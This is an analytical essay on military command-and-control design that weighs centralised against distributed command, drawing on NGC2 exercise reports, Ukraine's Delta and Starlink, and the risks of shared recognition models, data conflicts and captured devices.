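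The desert test in July 2026 was larger. Terrill (2026), in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reports about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies over ten days, and the test's director told Axios that it had more command nodes and covered more ground than Ivy Mass (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized". Simulated units added message traffic to the network, but Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, reports that the simulation team was still developing a realistic model of degraded connections. None of these accounts gives the share of messages that arrived, the delay under jamming or the number of units whose maps were wrong.

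### Ukraine, and the missing comparison

In Watling's view, Ukraine's wartime use of Starlink has shown that scattered units can rely on a shared store of information reached by satellite. Delta, Ukraine's system for gathering intelligence from many sources, also gives scattered users a common picture. Delta is stronger evidence for sharing data among scattered users than for abolishing the centre. Its adoption in wartime suggests that soldiers find it useful, but doesn't show how it performs when links fail or a false report enters it.

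Starlink's thousands of satellites make the network hard to destroy, but one company runs all of them, so users still depend on a single supplier.

The argument for distributed command rests mostly on the vulnerability of large headquarters. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that a conventional command post near the Ukrainian front survives for minutes. This is a strong reason to disperse people and antennas, but a weaker one for letting every unit choose its own targets. To compare central and distributed command, an army would need to run the same battle with both, under the same jamming, and count missed targets, wrong targets and the time each system took to correct a planted error. The NGC2 exercises had no centralised division for comparison, and they changed the equipment, organisation and tactics at once.

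### What distribution costs

When a link breaks, the copies of a record on either side of it can start to differ. A brigade may learn that a barracks has become a clinic while a cut-off battalion still has the old label. The battalion can either refuse to act on its copy or act knowing the copy may be wrong. An air-defence battery usually has to act, but a unit planning to strike a building can usually wait.

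Reconnecting doesn't automatically resolve conflicting entries. If the software keeps the most recent entry, an old label that a clerk retyped this morning will replace a report from an observer who saw the clinic yesterday. The software needs to compare the dates of the observations and flag any conflict it can't resolve for a person to decide.

Corrections also take longer to reach everyone. Suppose a headquarters sends a correction to 100 units every hour, and each unit has a 70 percent chance of being connected at each attempt. If the chances are independent, about 30 units still have the old record after the first attempt and about three after the third. The chance that all 100 have the correction passes 90 percent only after the sixth attempt. In practice, the unit closest to the target may be under heavy jamming and miss all six.

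A central data centre can run models too powerful for any one user's computer. But if a central model is right 90 percent of the time and a unit can reach it only 70 percent of the time, relying on it alone gives the unit a right answer 63 percent of the time. A weaker model on the unit's own computer that is always available and right 80 percent of the time would do better. Using the central model whenever possible, with the local one as a backup, would raise the figure to 87 percent.

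Putting more equipment near the front also gives the enemy more to capture. If each of 2,500 devices has a one in 1,000 chance of being captured on a given day, the force will lose two or three a day on average. Watling proposes that any member of a network should be able to eject a device, and that existing members should approve each request to join, in case a captured soldier gives up a password. These measures keep the enemy out of the network but don't erase what is already on the device. An enemy who can extract the recognition model could test camouflage against it at leisure.

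In a mobile ad hoc network, constant relaying drains batteries, and routing becomes more complex as the network grows. Watling would therefore use these networks for companies and their attached units, but thinks they are unsuitable for connecting a whole army.

Control of long-range weapons is the hardest thing to distribute. If three brigades each spot the same launcher and each fire two missiles at it, the army has used six missiles on one target. Kott says that a higher headquarters has to coordinate missiles and cyberattacks that start thousands of miles apart and converge on one target. Watling agrees, because forward units have fewer kinds of sensor to check a distant sighting and so are more likely to misidentify targets. They also can't judge whether another unit needs the missile more.

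Watling would protect the fire-control headquarters by making it small and hard to find. He estimates it could fit into ten shipping containers on vehicles, with seven support vehicles, and could hide in a supermarket depot. Fibre-optic cables would connect it to transmitters some distance away, so that an enemy who traced the signals would not find the staff.

### The same model in every unit

Copying a model to every unit removes the dependence on a distant computer, but the units can still all fail together because they use the same model. Baran (1962) wrote in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that extra parts can increase reliability exponentially, but only if disturbances affect each part more or less independently. Running copies on separate computers can therefore protect against bombing, but not against camouflage that fools the model, because every copy will make the same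 mistake.

The November 2025 exercise illustrates how a local choice could spread. Ellis said that staff had spent a week training a model to recognise old wrecks on the firing range as tanks, so that the artillery would have something to shoot at. That made sense on a range, but if every unit in a war received this model, all of them might waste shells on wrecks, and none would have a differently trained copy to check it against.

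A force can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. If five units out of 100 try a new model for three days, they may find a serious flaw while the other 95 still have the old version. Those 95 also wait three days for any improvement, which could be dangerous if the old model has stopped recognising enemy vehicles. Keeping the old version on each device lets units switch back quickly. Giving units different models would also help, but only to the extent that the models make different errors.

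Devices that run the same software can fail together even when their models differ. In the British air traffic failure, one flight plan stopped two computers because both ran the same program. In a mesh, nodes forward messages to their neighbours. If each node forwarded a faulty message before its own software crashed, the message could crash every device. Checking messages in a separate program before the main software opens them can protect the nodes.

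### Hubs, spokes and shared control

Most working designs keep some kind of centre. NGC2 uses hubs and spokes. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes the hubs as vehicles with enough computing power to run applications locally when outside connections are poor. Other vehicles, the spokes, use the applications through a hub. Ellis's armoured vehicle was the main hub at Ivy Mass. Army staff interviewed by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describe the cloud as a store that keeps a division's data available to others even while some of the division's nodes are disconnected.

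This arrangement replaces one large point of failure with several smaller ones. If six hubs each serve a sixth of a division, losing one cuts off a sixth of the users until they can connect to another. The remaining hubs need enough spare capacity to take on those users. If all six normally run at 90 percent of capacity, the other five would have to run at 108 percent.

Authority can be mixed in the same way. Watling proposes that requests for artillery normally go through the fire-control headquarters. Where guns support a particular battalion, the headquarters could approve certain requests in advance, so that the battalion could send them straight to the guns. Long-range missiles would stay under central control.

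Data and models can also follow different rules, as they did in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts centrally from teams with their own methods. A hybrid for a division might look like this:

| Function | Normal arrangement | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of nearby troops | Local mesh, with summaries sent to headquarters | The company keeps sharing them |
| Recognising vehicles | Large model at a hub | A smaller model on the vehicle takes over |
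| Records of buildings | One master record with dated copies | Units can read their copies but can't approve new fixed targets from them |
| Artillery supporting a battalion | Headquarters approves certain requests in advance | The battalion and the guns continue over any direct link |
| Long-range missiles | Fire-control headquarters | A second, hidden headquarters takes over |

Soldiers need to know these rules before the link fails and practise switching between them. The second headquarters also needs recent data and a clear signal that it is in charge. If it takes over because of a broken link while the first is still working, the two headquarters may assign the same missiles to different targets.
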